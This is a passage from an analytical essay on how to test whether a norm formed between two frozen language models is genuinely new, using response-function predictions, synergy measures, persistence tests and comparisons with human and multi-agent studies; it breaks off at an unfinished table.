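The first two clauses require that one model have all the hours each day and that both get the same total, so the models have to alternate in some way. Much of the yielding rule therefore recombines A's equality and B's all-or-nothing allocation, even though the rule lies off the line between A and B.

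The third clause adds something only if it differs from a fixed rota. Suppose Tuesday is B's turn and B lets A go first. On Wednesday, a rota would give the hours to A, but the third clause gives B first claim. If the pair follows the rota in such cases, every part of its rule has a source. If it follows the third clause, the experimenter should look again at B's complaint on day six, which already implies that whoever gives way should get something in return. Only the form of that return, first claim on the next day, came from A.

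## Predicting the pair's norm from each model measured separately

A rule can be predictable even if it includes a clause with no earlier source. If separate measurements of A and B are enough to predict that the pair will reach the yielding rule in about 70 of 100 runs, the rule fails grade three of novelty, however surprising it looked in the transcripts. Grade three is the hardest test a rule can pass, because grade four is impossible.

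The experimenter first measures each model's response function, which is the probability that the model takes each action given what it has seen so far. A program then uses the two functions to simulate many interactions between the models, without running either one. Finally, the experimenter runs the actual models together and checks whether the norm appears as often as it did in the simulations.

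### Two words and two response functions

Suppose models A and B must agree on one of two words, X or Y, and choose at the same time each round. In round one, each chooses X with probability 0.5. After any mismatch, A chooses X with probability 0.85, and B does so with probability 0.6. Once they match, they keep the word. These probabilities are invented, though 0.85 is close to how often Llama-3.1 chose the letter M after two particular mismatches in the naming game.

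In round one, the two match on X a quarter of the time and on Y a quarter of the time, and they differ in the other half of runs. After a mismatch, the next round has three possible results:

- both choose X, with probability $0.85 \times 0.6 = 0.51$;
- both choose Y, with probability $0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.06$;
- they differ again, with probability $0.43$, and play another round with the same probabilities.

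The share of runs in each state then develops as follows:

| After round | Settled on X | Settled on Y | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 29.3% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 66.2% | 29.8% | 4.0% |
| Eventually | 69.7% | 30.3% | 0% |

The last row follows from the fact that a run that starts with a mismatch ends on X with probability $0.51/(0.51+0.06)$, or about 0.895, however long it takes:

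$$P(\text{X}) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.06} \approx 0.697$$

The pair ends on X about 70% of the time, although neither model preferred X at first. All of this bias comes from the numbers 0.85 and 0.6, which an experimenter can measure by describing a failed round to each model on its own. Someone who had tested only first choices might wrongly conclude that the interaction created the bias. By the same calculation, A ends on X 73.5% of the time with a copy of itself, and B does so 59.6% of the time. The mixed pair lies between these two figures, so the averaging null would also have explained the result.

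The prediction doesn't need very precise measurements. With 200 queries per model, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90 for A and from 0.53 to 0.67 for B, which gives predictions between 66% and 72%. Chance alone would spread the result of 100 real runs more widely, from about 61 to 79. A result of 90 would be far outside that range, and no values for the two probabilities could produce it, because a quarter of runs settle on Y in round one. The description of the models would have to be wrong in some other way. For example, they might sometimes abandon a word after matching on it.

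### Response functions of real models

Flint and colleagues applied this method to groups of copies playing the naming game with two words. Their simulated agents looked up the probabilities the researchers had recorded for all 1,365 possible histories of up to five rounds. The prompts required the answer before any explanation, so the researchers could read each word's probability directly instead of estimating it from samples.

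They first checked this shortcut for Phi-4 with three remembered rounds, comparing the stored probabilities with 1,000 freely written answers for each of 64 histories. Four histories differed significantly at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about three. They also ran groups of real models for three cases, two with Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1, and the share of groups that settled on each word closely matched the simulations. With only 50 real runs per group size, or 20 for Llama, these comparisons could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. They did not compare real groups with simulations for the other two models, GPT-4o and Qwen.

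The simulations covered eleven word pairs and showed that interaction can amplify, create or reverse a bias. It amplified one when GPT and Llama groups settled on "Mexican" over "American" more often than single agents chose it at the start. It created one for "White" and "African", where both models were neutral without a history but their groups were biased. It reversed one when Llama groups settled on the word that single agents had chosen less often.

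Larger groups were also more predictable. The share of GPT groups that settled on "African" rose with group size from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but this luck averages out in larger groups, where the models' responses to their histories decide it. Some biases determined the outcome even in groups of two, as when Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall" and ended on the same word every time.

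The researchers also simulated agents that ignored their history and had a single fixed preference, but this simpler model predicted much worse. Phi-4 groups came closest to it, but even they departed from it strongly for five of the eleven word pairs.

For a pair, a program could calculate the exact chance of every outcome without random simulation. Two models that only play each other remember the same rounds with the roles swapped, so each of the 1,365 possible histories describes both models' memories. The calculation would take 2,730 prompts, 1,365 for each model.

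The program also needs the rules of the interaction. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the same response functions and varied only who could meet whom. In groups of 1,000 GPT agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 71% when each agent had only four possible partners. The reversal became complete in groups of 100,000. The same word won throughout in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, but the exceptions show that two correct response functions can give a wrong prediction if the program has the wrong interaction rules. For A and B, the program would have to reproduce the speaking order, the memory limit and whether the models answer at the same time.

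### A variable left out

Predictions can also fail because the measurement left out something the models respond to. The clearest evidence is in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026). The researchers simulated 1,000 agents on a social network, all running Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it, then decided whether to share it. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start, and the researchers recorded how far it spread.

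To predict the spread, they asked the model 200 times whether to share, for every combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. A simulation using the resulting probabilities closely reproduced the cascades among the real agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

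The prediction failed when the researchers used only the fraction of contacts who had shared a post and averaged over the number of contacts. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. With the averaged response, the researchers usually overestimated how easily posts would spread, but for a post about gun rights on the sparsest network, they failed to predict a cascade that reached about 73% of agents. Because the errors went in both directions, no single correction factor could have fixed the predictions.

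The success is less impressive than it may sound, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a measurement that varied all three was bound to describe them almost completely. The failure of the averaged response is more instructive, because someone who had used it would have seen the real agents do something they had not predicted from the individual measurements, and might have called it emergent.

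Averaging can mislead just as badly in the X and Y game. Suppose that after a mismatch, each model always adopts the word the other just used. Every pair that starts with a mismatch then swaps words forever. Each model still chooses X half the time on average, so a program that used only this average would predict that nearly all pairs agree within five rounds.

### From fixed choices to conversation

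Neither study tested mixed pairs, because Flint and colleagues put only copies of one model in each group and Baumann and Starnini used a single model throughout. Baumann and Starnini say that predicting a mixed population would take a separate response function for each model. For a fixed choice between two words, measuring two models takes only twice as much work as measuring one.

Conversation is harder to predict because the number of possible histories has no limit. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) took a first step in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, using mixed pairs drawn from seven open-weight models. Two models each labelled a short text, for example as sarcastic or literal, and gave a reason. When they disagreed, one saw the other's label and reason, then answered again. The researchers scored the shift from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model always changed its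 answer).

How consistently a model labelled texts when alone did not predict how much it would shift in response to another model. Gemma 27B gave the same label on all ten attempts for about 98% of the texts in the sarcasm test, yet its average shift on that test was 0.89. Across all the models, the shift depended more on which model was responding than on which model it was responding to. It also depended on the rest of the prompt. Qwen 72B shifted by 0.13 in response to Llama 70B, but by 0.76 when the prompt left out Qwen's own earlier answer.

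The paper concludes that nobody can infer how interacting models will behave from their individual properties. The properties it tested were size and certainty when alone, so the result doesn't necessarily rule out predictions based on response functions. The listening model's shift is itself part of its response function, because the model only read a fixed text that could have come from anyone. The paper also found that listeners matter more than speakers. This is encouraging for A and B, because it suggests that A's responses to other models' messages may be a fair guide to its responses to B's.

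The paper also reports that some models shift more, and others less, with a copy of themselves than with a different model. This comparison is less secure because a model can disagree with its copy only about texts on which its own answers vary, so the copies and the mixed pairs were arguing about different texts.

To cover a ten-day conversation, the experimenter has to sort messages into a small number of moves. Six might be enough for the budget example: claiming the hours, yielding, complaining, proposing a rule, accepting one, and anything else. If the next move depends on the last four, there are $6^4 = 1296$ possible histories. At 200 queries per history for each model, measuring two models would take about 520,000 queries, roughly a quarter of what Baumann and Starnini used for a single post.

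The 200 queries should use many different wordings of the same moves. If A yields to some complaints 10% of the time and to others 70% of the time, "complaining" is too broad a category. The wordings should come from solo runs, self-play or other models, because wordings from the pair's own runs could carry the norm into the measurement.

A simulation with a fixed set of moves also cannot produce a rule that has no move of its own. If the move "proposing a rule" does not distinguish the yielding rule from a fixed rota, the simulation will never end in the yielding rule, and the experimenter could mistake this for evidence of novelty. To avoid this, the experimenter can split the real pair's runs into two batches and use the first to decide which rule to look for and which moves to define. The experimenter then measures A and B separately, makes a prediction, and tests it on the second batch.

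Learning the response functions from the pair's own runs wouldn't test whether the norm can be predicted from each model measured separately. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 32 agents exchange written messages about mathematics problems and political statements for eight rounds. A compact model borrowed from the physics of magnets then predicted how opinions would change on questions it had not been fitted to, and it did better than the standard alternatives. This is good evidence that conversations in natural language can have predictable outcomes. But the researchers estimated the model's parameters from agents that were already interacting, so its success doesn't show that the outcomes could have been predicted from agents measured alone.

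### What a successful or failed prediction means

If the prediction succeeds, the norm was derivable from A and B, even if neither had ever displayed it. In the X and Y game, we could work out that most pairs would settle on X without seeing any pair do so. Such a norm can still reach grade one, and it may be useful or harmful, but we cannot claim that the pair added something beyond its members' measured tendencies.

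One correct number is weak support for a prediction method, because a wrong method can get it right by luck. Baumann and Starnini also tried giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. This failed almost everywhere but came close by accident for one post on one network. An experimenter should therefore predict several things at once, such as how often A and B reach the yielding rule, on which day, and which of them proposes it.

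A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose separate measurements show that B complains at some point in 90% of runs, that A answers a complaint by proposing the yielding rule 60% of the time, and that B accepts the proposal 90% of the time. The predicted rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \approx 0.49$$

The real pair reaches the rule in 70 of 100 runs, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the prediction has failed. The experimenter then notices that B often complains again if A ignores its first complaint. Further tests show that B does this 80% of the time and that A again responds with the proposal 60% of the time. The new prediction is

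$$0.9 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.6) \times 0.9 \approx 0.64$$

This is within the margin of error. The first prediction failed because it left out B's persistence, which B has with or without A.

A frozen model given the same context has the same probabilities in a test as in a conversation. So if the prediction fails, the program's rules are right, and chance cannot explain the gap, the measurements must have missed something in the context. Complete measurements would amount to running the two models themselves, and the prediction could not fail. A claim that a rule reaches grade three therefore means little unless the experimenters state what they measured, just as a claim about grade two depends on the stated class of contexts.

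The important measure, then, is how much the experimenter has to add before the prediction works. Baumann and Starnini propose refining the response function step by step until the prediction matches the full simulation, and treating the first version that matches as the simplest adequate description of the agents. If adding one more fact about B produces a match, the yielding rule was an ordinary consequence of the two models' habits. If the prediction matches only when the program has nearly the whole transcript, there was no shorter way to find the rule than to run the pair. That would be the best evidence for grade three that frozen models can provide.

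### Information that no single agent carries

Another approach avoids measuring the models in isolation and looks for a statistical signature of joint behaviour in the interaction itself. It uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Researchers divide the information that two agents' actions provide about an outcome into four parts:

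$$I(A,B;\text{outcome}) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_A + \text{unique}_B + \text{synergy}$$

Redundant information about the outcome is available from either agent, and unique information from only one of them. Synergy is information available only from both agents together.

Round one of the X and Y game is a small example. A and B have a 50% chance of matching, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether they will. Learning that A chose X leaves the chance at 50%, because B is as likely to choose X as Y. A's choice alone therefore provides 0 bits, and so does B's. The two choices together determine whether they match and provide 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

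But two tossed coins also have one bit of synergy about whether they match, even though they don't coordinate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) gets closer to measuring coordination. It measures how well agents' present actions jointly predict what happens next, and compares the result with shuffled data. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten adjust in the same way, the total tends to overshoot in one direction and then the other, so the group does better when agents take different roles.

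Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the basic instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third added instructions to think about what the others might guess.

Riedl used the shuffled data to test null explanations. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which destroyed any stable roles but left every total unchanged. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which broke the link between one stretch of play and the next. Riedl also simulated agents that each searched for the number independently by repeatedly halving the range.

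About 32% of groups showed significantly more synergy between pairs of agents than the shuffled data did, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The second test was whether the group's total error predicted its own future better than the individual guesses did. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually, though a test that combined all the groups was highly significant.

The results also depended on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected for the behaviour of the simulated searchers, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. With a simpler correction for trends over time, only the other two conditions did. The evidence is fairly strong that some synergy existed, but weaker about which groups had it. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they found the target.

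Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that all claims of emergence in AI should rest on this kind of measurement. They say researchers use words such as "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that nobody can compare or dispute the resulting claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. An advantage of this definition is that data can refute a claim of emergence.

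The amount of synergy depends on how researchers define the overlap between agents. Suppose the outcome in the X and Y game is whether both models choose X in round one. The total uncertainty about the outcome is 0.811 bits, and each model's choice alone provides 0.311 bits of information about it. On a common definition, these two contributions overlap completely, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. In an equivalent example, Riedl and Rosas use a stricter definition, which counts only what one can reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either choice, and get 0.311 bits of synergy. They accept that the theory does not determine which definition, parts, outcome or timescale to use, and they ask researchers to report how much their results depend on each.

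A more basic problem for A and B is that measuring synergy doesn't show where a pattern came from. In his third condition, Riedl prompted agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to complement them. Any division of roles that followed came at least partly from that instruction, but it would still count as synergy.

Riedl and Rosas count even drawing out hidden knowledge as synergy. In their example, a person answers a question correctly only after talking to an AI system. They consider the objection that the person may have known the answer all along, and reply that the knowledge is synergistic by definition because it appears only in the joint condition. So if B's complaint brings out A's latent disposition to propose the yielding rule, the result counts as synergy, but a claim of novelty at grade two has to exclude this case.

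An established norm may also show no synergy. Suppose A and B follow the yielding rule perfectly and alternate every day. Seeing either A take the hours today or B yield them is enough to know that B will take them tomorrow. Each model's action alone provides the full bit, so all the information is redundant. The pair's behaviour might have contained a lot of synergy while the two models were still working out the rule, but a test on later days would find none.

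Riedl's shuffling is still useful for checking whether A and B are responding to each other. The experimenter can combine A's daily claims from one run with B's from another. If A and B claim the same hours on 5% of days in real runs but on 50% of days in shuffled ones, each must be adjusting to its actual partner. If overlapping claims are just as rare in the shuffled runs, the two are probably following something they share without needing to interact, such as a fixed rota in which A always takes the odd-numbered days.

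## Whether the norm lasts and whether it recurs

A claim that A and B formed a norm needs evidence that the yielding rule persists within a run and recurs across runs. If they agree on the rule one day and ignore it the next, they have made a deal, not a norm, and if they reach it in one run out of 20, it may have been an accident. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread when the models are frozen, because a rule that always persists or appears in every run may have been in the models before they interacted.

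### Tests of persistence, from mild to severe

Each test in this table removes or disturbs more of the conversation in which the rule formed:

| Test | What remains | What survival of the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gets a new task | Both models and the whole transcript | The rule covers a type of situation |
| One model breaks the rule | The same, plus the breach | The rule can recover from a violation |
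| A fresh copy of B replaces B | A and its transcript | A can pass the rule on |
| B leaves and nobody replaces it | A and its transcript | A has made the rule a habit |
| The experimenter clears A's context | A's weights and first instructions | A had the rule before it met B |

To test the norm on a new task, the experimenter could have A and B share a single test server instead of a computing budget. If they start arguing again, their agreement covered only computing hours. To test whether the norm survives a breach, the experimenter can script one day on which B takes the hours out of turn and see whether the pair returns to the rule within a day or two.

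A fresh copy of B that replaces the original has to start with no history. If it received the whole transcript, it would have the same weights and the same text as the old B, so it would not be a replacement. Without that history, the newcomer will favour urgency, as B did on day one, and A has to lead it to the rule. If the original pair took six days to reach the rule and A and the newcomer take two, A has passed something on, because otherwise the newcomer should have needed about six days too. The experimenter can later replace A in the same way, so that neither member of the original pair is left.

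A joint norm depends on the partner, so it does not have to last after B leaves. A may reasonably go back to equal splits when it manages both tasks alone, just as a British driver stops keeping left in France.

### Why a cleared context reverses the test

Among people, the more a habit survives, the more deeply they seem to have acquired it. With frozen weights, this reasoning fails at the last row of the table. Clearing A's context leaves only its original instructions, $c_A$, and the same function as before, so

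$$P_A(R \mid c_A)\ \text{after the conversation} \;=\; P_A(R \mid c_A)\ \text{before it}$$

If A follows the yielding rule in 40% of runs after the experimenter clears its context, it would have done so in about 40% of runs before it met B. Testing A after a reset is therefore equivalent to testing it alone, and a new norm has to fail that test. A norm that survives a complete reset may seem strong, but its survival shows that it was not new.

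The exception is a system that stores something outside the conversation. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and A might have written "B gave way on Thursday, so B goes first on Friday". If the rule returns with the notes and disappears without them, A acquired the rule and stored it in the notes. A forgotten calendar or log file could also preserve the rule, so the experimenter has to check that no stored record remains after clearing the context.

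The other way the rule could last is through further training. If a developer fine-tuned A on transcripts of the pair, the change to its weights might lead A to follow the rule even with an empty context. That would be evidence that A had acquired the rule, provided that a second copy of A, fine-tuned on equally long transcripts in which no rule formed, did not follow it.

### People who kept the group's estimate

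Research on people began with an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a completely dark room appears to move, with nothing to show how far. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had 19 people each judge the distance 100 times while alone. Each person settled on their own range, and their median estimates ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

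Sherif then studied people in pairs and threes. In four pairs, the partners first judged alone, and their medians differed by 2.01 to 6.81 inches. After three sessions of calling out their estimates together, they differed by less than 0.8 inches. Four other pairs judged together for the first three sessions, and the partners' medians never differed by more than 0.38 inches. When they judged alone in a fourth session, on another day, their medians differed by only 0.18 to 0.73 inches, and seven of the eight people stayed within 0.4 inches of their own median from the last joint session.

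This is good evidence that people had acquired the estimate from the group, because people who have never met give such different estimates. Some of the persistence is ordinary consistency, though, since four people who judged alone on three different days also kept roughly the same median. Although Sherif called these estimates norms, nothing suggests that anyone treated a different estimate as a fault.

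The people in Sherif's last session had left the room but still remembered it. The equivalent for A is working alone with the transcript in its context. If A's context is cleared, A is more like someone who never joined a group.

### Norms that outlive their founders

In 1961, R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the same illusion to test whether a norm could persist after everyone who started it had left. They planted confederates who claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, when people without confederates averaged about 4. They replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, then replaced those participants too. The estimates stayed exaggerated for several rounds of replacement after the last confederate left, but they fell steadily because each newcomer judged the distance to be slightly shorter than the older members did.

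In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif (1976) repeated the experiment with a moderate and an extreme exaggeration. Groups without confederates settled at about 4.5 inches. The percentages below are the share of judgments still within the confederates' range.

| Generation after the confederates left | Norm of about 12 inches: median | Within range | Norm of about 18 inches: median | Within range |
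|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 | 91% | 16.5 | 63% |
| Fourth | 9.5 | 72% | 7.7 | 5% |
| Eighth | 7.5 | 27% | 6.0 | 2% |

The extreme norm started further from 4.5 inches than the moderate norm, and it also lost a larger share of its remaining distance in each generation, about a quarter compared with about a tenth on these medians. These rates are rough because the experiment included only two groups per condition.

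Arbitrary norms do not always fade. MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, in which three people had to name numbers that added up to a target without communicating. The first group received a procedure, and new members replaced old ones over eleven generations. Groups dropped complicated procedures for easier ones by the fourth generation but kept easy ones to the end, even though at least 25 procedures would have worked. An arbitrary rule can apparently last when it is one of many that would work equally well, but it tends to wear away when it goes against what people would otherwise do.

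If each new copy that replaces A or B moves the pair a little closer to equal splits or to urgency, the yielding rule goes against the newcomers' own tendencies, as one would expect of a rule that neither model held before. If the rule survives ten replacements unchanged, it may be a convention that newcomers pick up easily, or these models may tend towards it anyway.

### How much it takes to overturn a convention

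Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the strength of conventions in their naming game by trying to overturn them. They started groups of copies with the same single letter in every agent's memory, then added a committed minority, a few agents that always played the other letter. Groups that started with no history preferred the letter M.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
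|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The Llama-3 row is not strictly comparable, because its agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the researchers did only three runs instead of ten. For Llama-2, 16 out of 24 agents is no longer a minority.

The zero means that Llama-3.1 groups switched from Q to M with no committed agents. They did so straight away, even though every agent remembered only successful rounds of Q. Groups of the other three models stayed on whichever letter they started with. But a single committed agent could make 48 copies of Llama-3 give up Q, so a convention that looks stable when left alone may be very fragile. An experimenter who only lets A and B carry on for another month would miss this fragility.

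In a pair, the nearest thing to a committed minority is a partner that repeatedly breaks the rule. The experimenter can script B to ignore the yielding rule for one day, two days and so on before returning to it, and find how many days it takes before A no longer returns to it too. The same test can be run for comparison on a planted rule, such as a fixed rota that an invented transcript shows A and B following for ten days. If A and B drift from the rota to the yielding rule without prompting, as Llama-3.1 drifted from Q to M, they tend toward the yielding rule even when they start from another one. This makes the yielding rule robust, but it also makes it more likely that A or B was disposed to follow it all along.

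### Following a rule or continuing a text

Any behaviour that persists in a frozen model does so through the text in its context, so A may only be continuing a pattern rather than following a norm. Models can sustain a pattern that nobody would call a norm. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of messages in which Mistral-7B wrote 12 hashtags in one message and 283 in the next. By the 45th message, it was producing almost nothing except hashtags with short descriptions.

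The Llama-3.1 groups that left Q are a counterexample in the other direction, because an agent that only continued its history would have played Q forever.

The experimenter can tell the two apart for A by editing the transcript before the next day begins. One version keeps the record of who yielded but deletes every statement of the rule. Another keeps the statement but makes the record irregular. A third puts the same facts in different words and a different layout. If A's behaviour changes with the layout but not with the facts, A is probably copying.

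A stronger test uses a situation that the transcript doesn't cover. Suppose B yields on day ten, which under the rule gives it first claim "tomorrow", but the machine is down on day eleven. The experimenter can ask A and B separately, each with its own transcript, who should go first on day twelve. If both answer that B's claim carries over, they are applying the rule's purpose to a case they could not have copied. It also helps to ask fresh copies that have only a one-line statement of the rule. If they give the same answer, the inference is easy and shows little about what A and B had worked out.

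### The recurrence dilemma

Suppose the rule lasts, and an experimenter starts the pair afresh 20 times. Either outcome seems to count against a new norm. If A and B reach the same rule in every run, it was no fluke, but it looks like a tendency built into the models. If they reach a different rule each time, no tendency explains the result, but each rule looks like an arbitrary choice, such as calling the budget "the pot" in one run and "the fund" in another.

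Separating the kind of rule from its content resolves much of this. In an invented example, A and B agree in 14 of 20 runs that whoever gives way should get something in return. The return is first claim on the next day in six runs, two extra hours later in the week in five, and the choice of time slot in three. The kind of rule is the same in all 14, but the content varies about as much as it would by chance. Two of these runs picked at random have the same content 31% of the time, compared with 33% if the three options were equally likely.

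The claim of novelty should then be about the repayment of concessions, since that is what recurs. The exact form of repayment is a convention and need not recur for the claim to hold. Whether the recurrence points to a built-in tendency depends on the controls. If two copies of A also come to repay concessions, the tendency came from A. If only the mixed pair does, the tendency belongs to the pair in the practical sense, and the rule may reach grade three of novelty, though it could still fail grade two.

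This solution is open to abuse because the result depends on how broadly the experimenter defines "the kind". If it is as broad as "they found some way to share", it will recur in nearly every pairing, and if it includes the exact number of hours, it will never recur. The experimenter has to choose the definition before counting.

Sherif's *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* reports that groups facing the light establish a range and a standard of their own, which may vary from group to group within limits. Every group in the naming game also formed a convention, but how much its content varied between groups depended on the options. Llama-3 groups settled on X over Y, and on "Alice" over "Bob", in 40 of 40 runs. They settled on F over J in only 24 of 40, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

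### Chains that converge on what the learners already favour

There is a mathematical reason to be suspicious of a rule that appears whatever the starting point. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains in which each learner sees data from the previous one, guesses the language behind the data, and uses that guess to produce data for the next learner. The learners all have the same prior $p(h)$, which is how probable they consider each language $h$ before seeing any data. Each learner samples its guess from the posterior, the probabilities revised in the light of the data $d$:

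$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

Over many generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to its prior probability, regardless of the first learner's data. The prior is a resting point because, if guesses already follow it, the data they produce have probabilities $p(d)=\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)$, and the next learner's guesses follow it again:

$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h)$$

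With only two languages, the long-run share of the first is

$$\theta_1 = \frac{q_{12}}{q_{12}+q_{21}}$$

where $q_{12}$ is the chance that a learner who hears the second language acquires the first, and $q_{21}$ the chance of the opposite error. Each generation multiplies the distance from this share by $1-q_{12}-q_{21}$.

In the budget example, suppose a newcomer whose partner follows the yielding rule returns the pair to equal splits 5% of the time, and a newcomer whose partner splits equally introduces the yielding rule 2% of the time. By the formula, the long-run share of the yielding rule is $0.02/0.07$, or 29%. Yet if every chain starts with the rule, 63% have it after ten replacements. The rule can therefore look strongly persistent over ten replacements even though only a minority of chains will have it in the long run.

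If neither error ever happens, each language is what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. A chain that enters a sink never leaves, so the outcome depends entirely on where the chain starts. Agents that almost always repeat a letter that has just matched fit this description fairly well. So a convention can be very persistent and still differ from run to run. If chains return to the same rule from any start, that rule probably reflects what the learners already favoured.

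In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used chains of repeated estimates to measure the prior of a frozen model, GPT-4. The model received the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. Software generated ten new flips from that estimate, and the process repeated twelve times in each of 100 chains. The chains started from coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, but most ended with estimates close to 0 or 100%, as similar chains with people do, so the final estimates came from the model rather than the starting data.

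The theorem requires learners that sample their guesses. If they always choose the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much data each one passes on. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for finding out which of these a given model does. The theorem also assumes that all learners share one prior, which A and B presumably do not.

### The telephone game with one model and with two

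Perez and colleagues make no assumption about priors. They gave a model a human-written text with instructions to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it, then passed the result to a fresh copy with the same instructions, 50 times in all. They did this with six models and 20 starting texts, five times each, and measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of every message.

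Texts that started out different often became similar. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. In one chain, an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam had become a tender farewell to a dead friend after 50 continuations. When the task was only to rephrase, the same message remained an angry letter ending a friendship. In general, looser tasks led to stronger convergence.

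To measure this, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

If $|s|<1$, applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed point, the attractor, at $I/(1-s)$. Its strength is $1-s$, which is 1 when the starting value makes no difference. An experimenter could test A and B the same way by planting different starting rules. Suppose pairs that start by giving no extra hours for yielding end up giving 2.4, and pairs that start by giving 5 end up giving 3.4. Then $s = 0.2$ and $I = 2.4$, so the attractor is 3 extra hours and its strength is 0.8. A strong attractor in the mixed pair, with none near it in either self-play pairing, would be better evidence that the norm is new than any number of runs from a single starting point.

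Perez and colleagues tried mixed chains, in which Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B took turns. The mixed chain's attractor often lay between the two models' own attractors, but not always. If each model moved a text a fixed fraction of the way towards its own attractor, every step would be a weighted average, and the mixed chain's attractor would always lie between theirs. The exceptions count against that assumption, but they are weak evidence of anything new, because the comparison covers one pair of models, the estimates are noisy, and a text's length is not a rule.

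### Conventions that differ from one training run to the next

The clearest cases of one kind of rule with different contents come from the card game Hanabi, where players have to agree on what a hint means. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve programs by having each play with itself. The programs averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when each played with itself, and 2.52 when they played with one another. In one mismatched pair, both programs had learned a private meaning for hints about a certain colour, but one gave the hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

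The twelve programs differed in design as well as in random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Seed alone may matter less, since a stronger program from earlier work scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) tests this more cleanly in a tiny version of the game with two possible conventions. Of 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, some settled on each convention, and programs with different conventions miscoordinated. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) also found that runs with similar final scores can learn very different conventions.

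Hu and colleagues then shuffled the colour names separately for each player during training, so that no private meaning could depend on a particular colour. The average score between separately trained programs rose from 2.52 to 15.32.

These programs store their conventions in their weights, so clearing the context doesn't erase them, as it would erase A's. For A and B, random token sampling plays the role of the seed. The experimenter can still pair strangers in the same way, by having A from run 3 and B from run 11 each keep their own transcript and meet on day eleven. If one expects first claim and the other expects extra hours, they will disagree about the form of repayment. If they then quickly agree that some repayment is due, and fresh copies take much longer to do so, the kind of rule has carried over.

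Languages that models invent show a similar structure. *Searching for Structure* (2024) had pairs of language models communicate in an artificial vocabulary that began as random strings, then passed it on to new learners. In one language it prints, words end in "su", "pepi" or "pitite" depending on whether there are one, two or three objects. A bias towards regularity could explain why the words have an ending for number, but other syllables would have worked just as well.

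### Counting runs

The unit in these statistics has to be the run. Suppose each of 20 runs lasts ten days. It is tempting to report 200 observations, but once a pair has adopted a rule, the later days mostly repeat the earlier ones. If days within a run have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs of $m$ days are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 200 days are worth 22, hardly more than the number of runs. The same goes for messages, of which there may be thousands.

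In the invented results, the mixed pair reached a repayment rule in 14 of 20 runs. Suppose that neither self-play pairing reached one in any of its own 20 runs:

| Pairing | Runs with the rule | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
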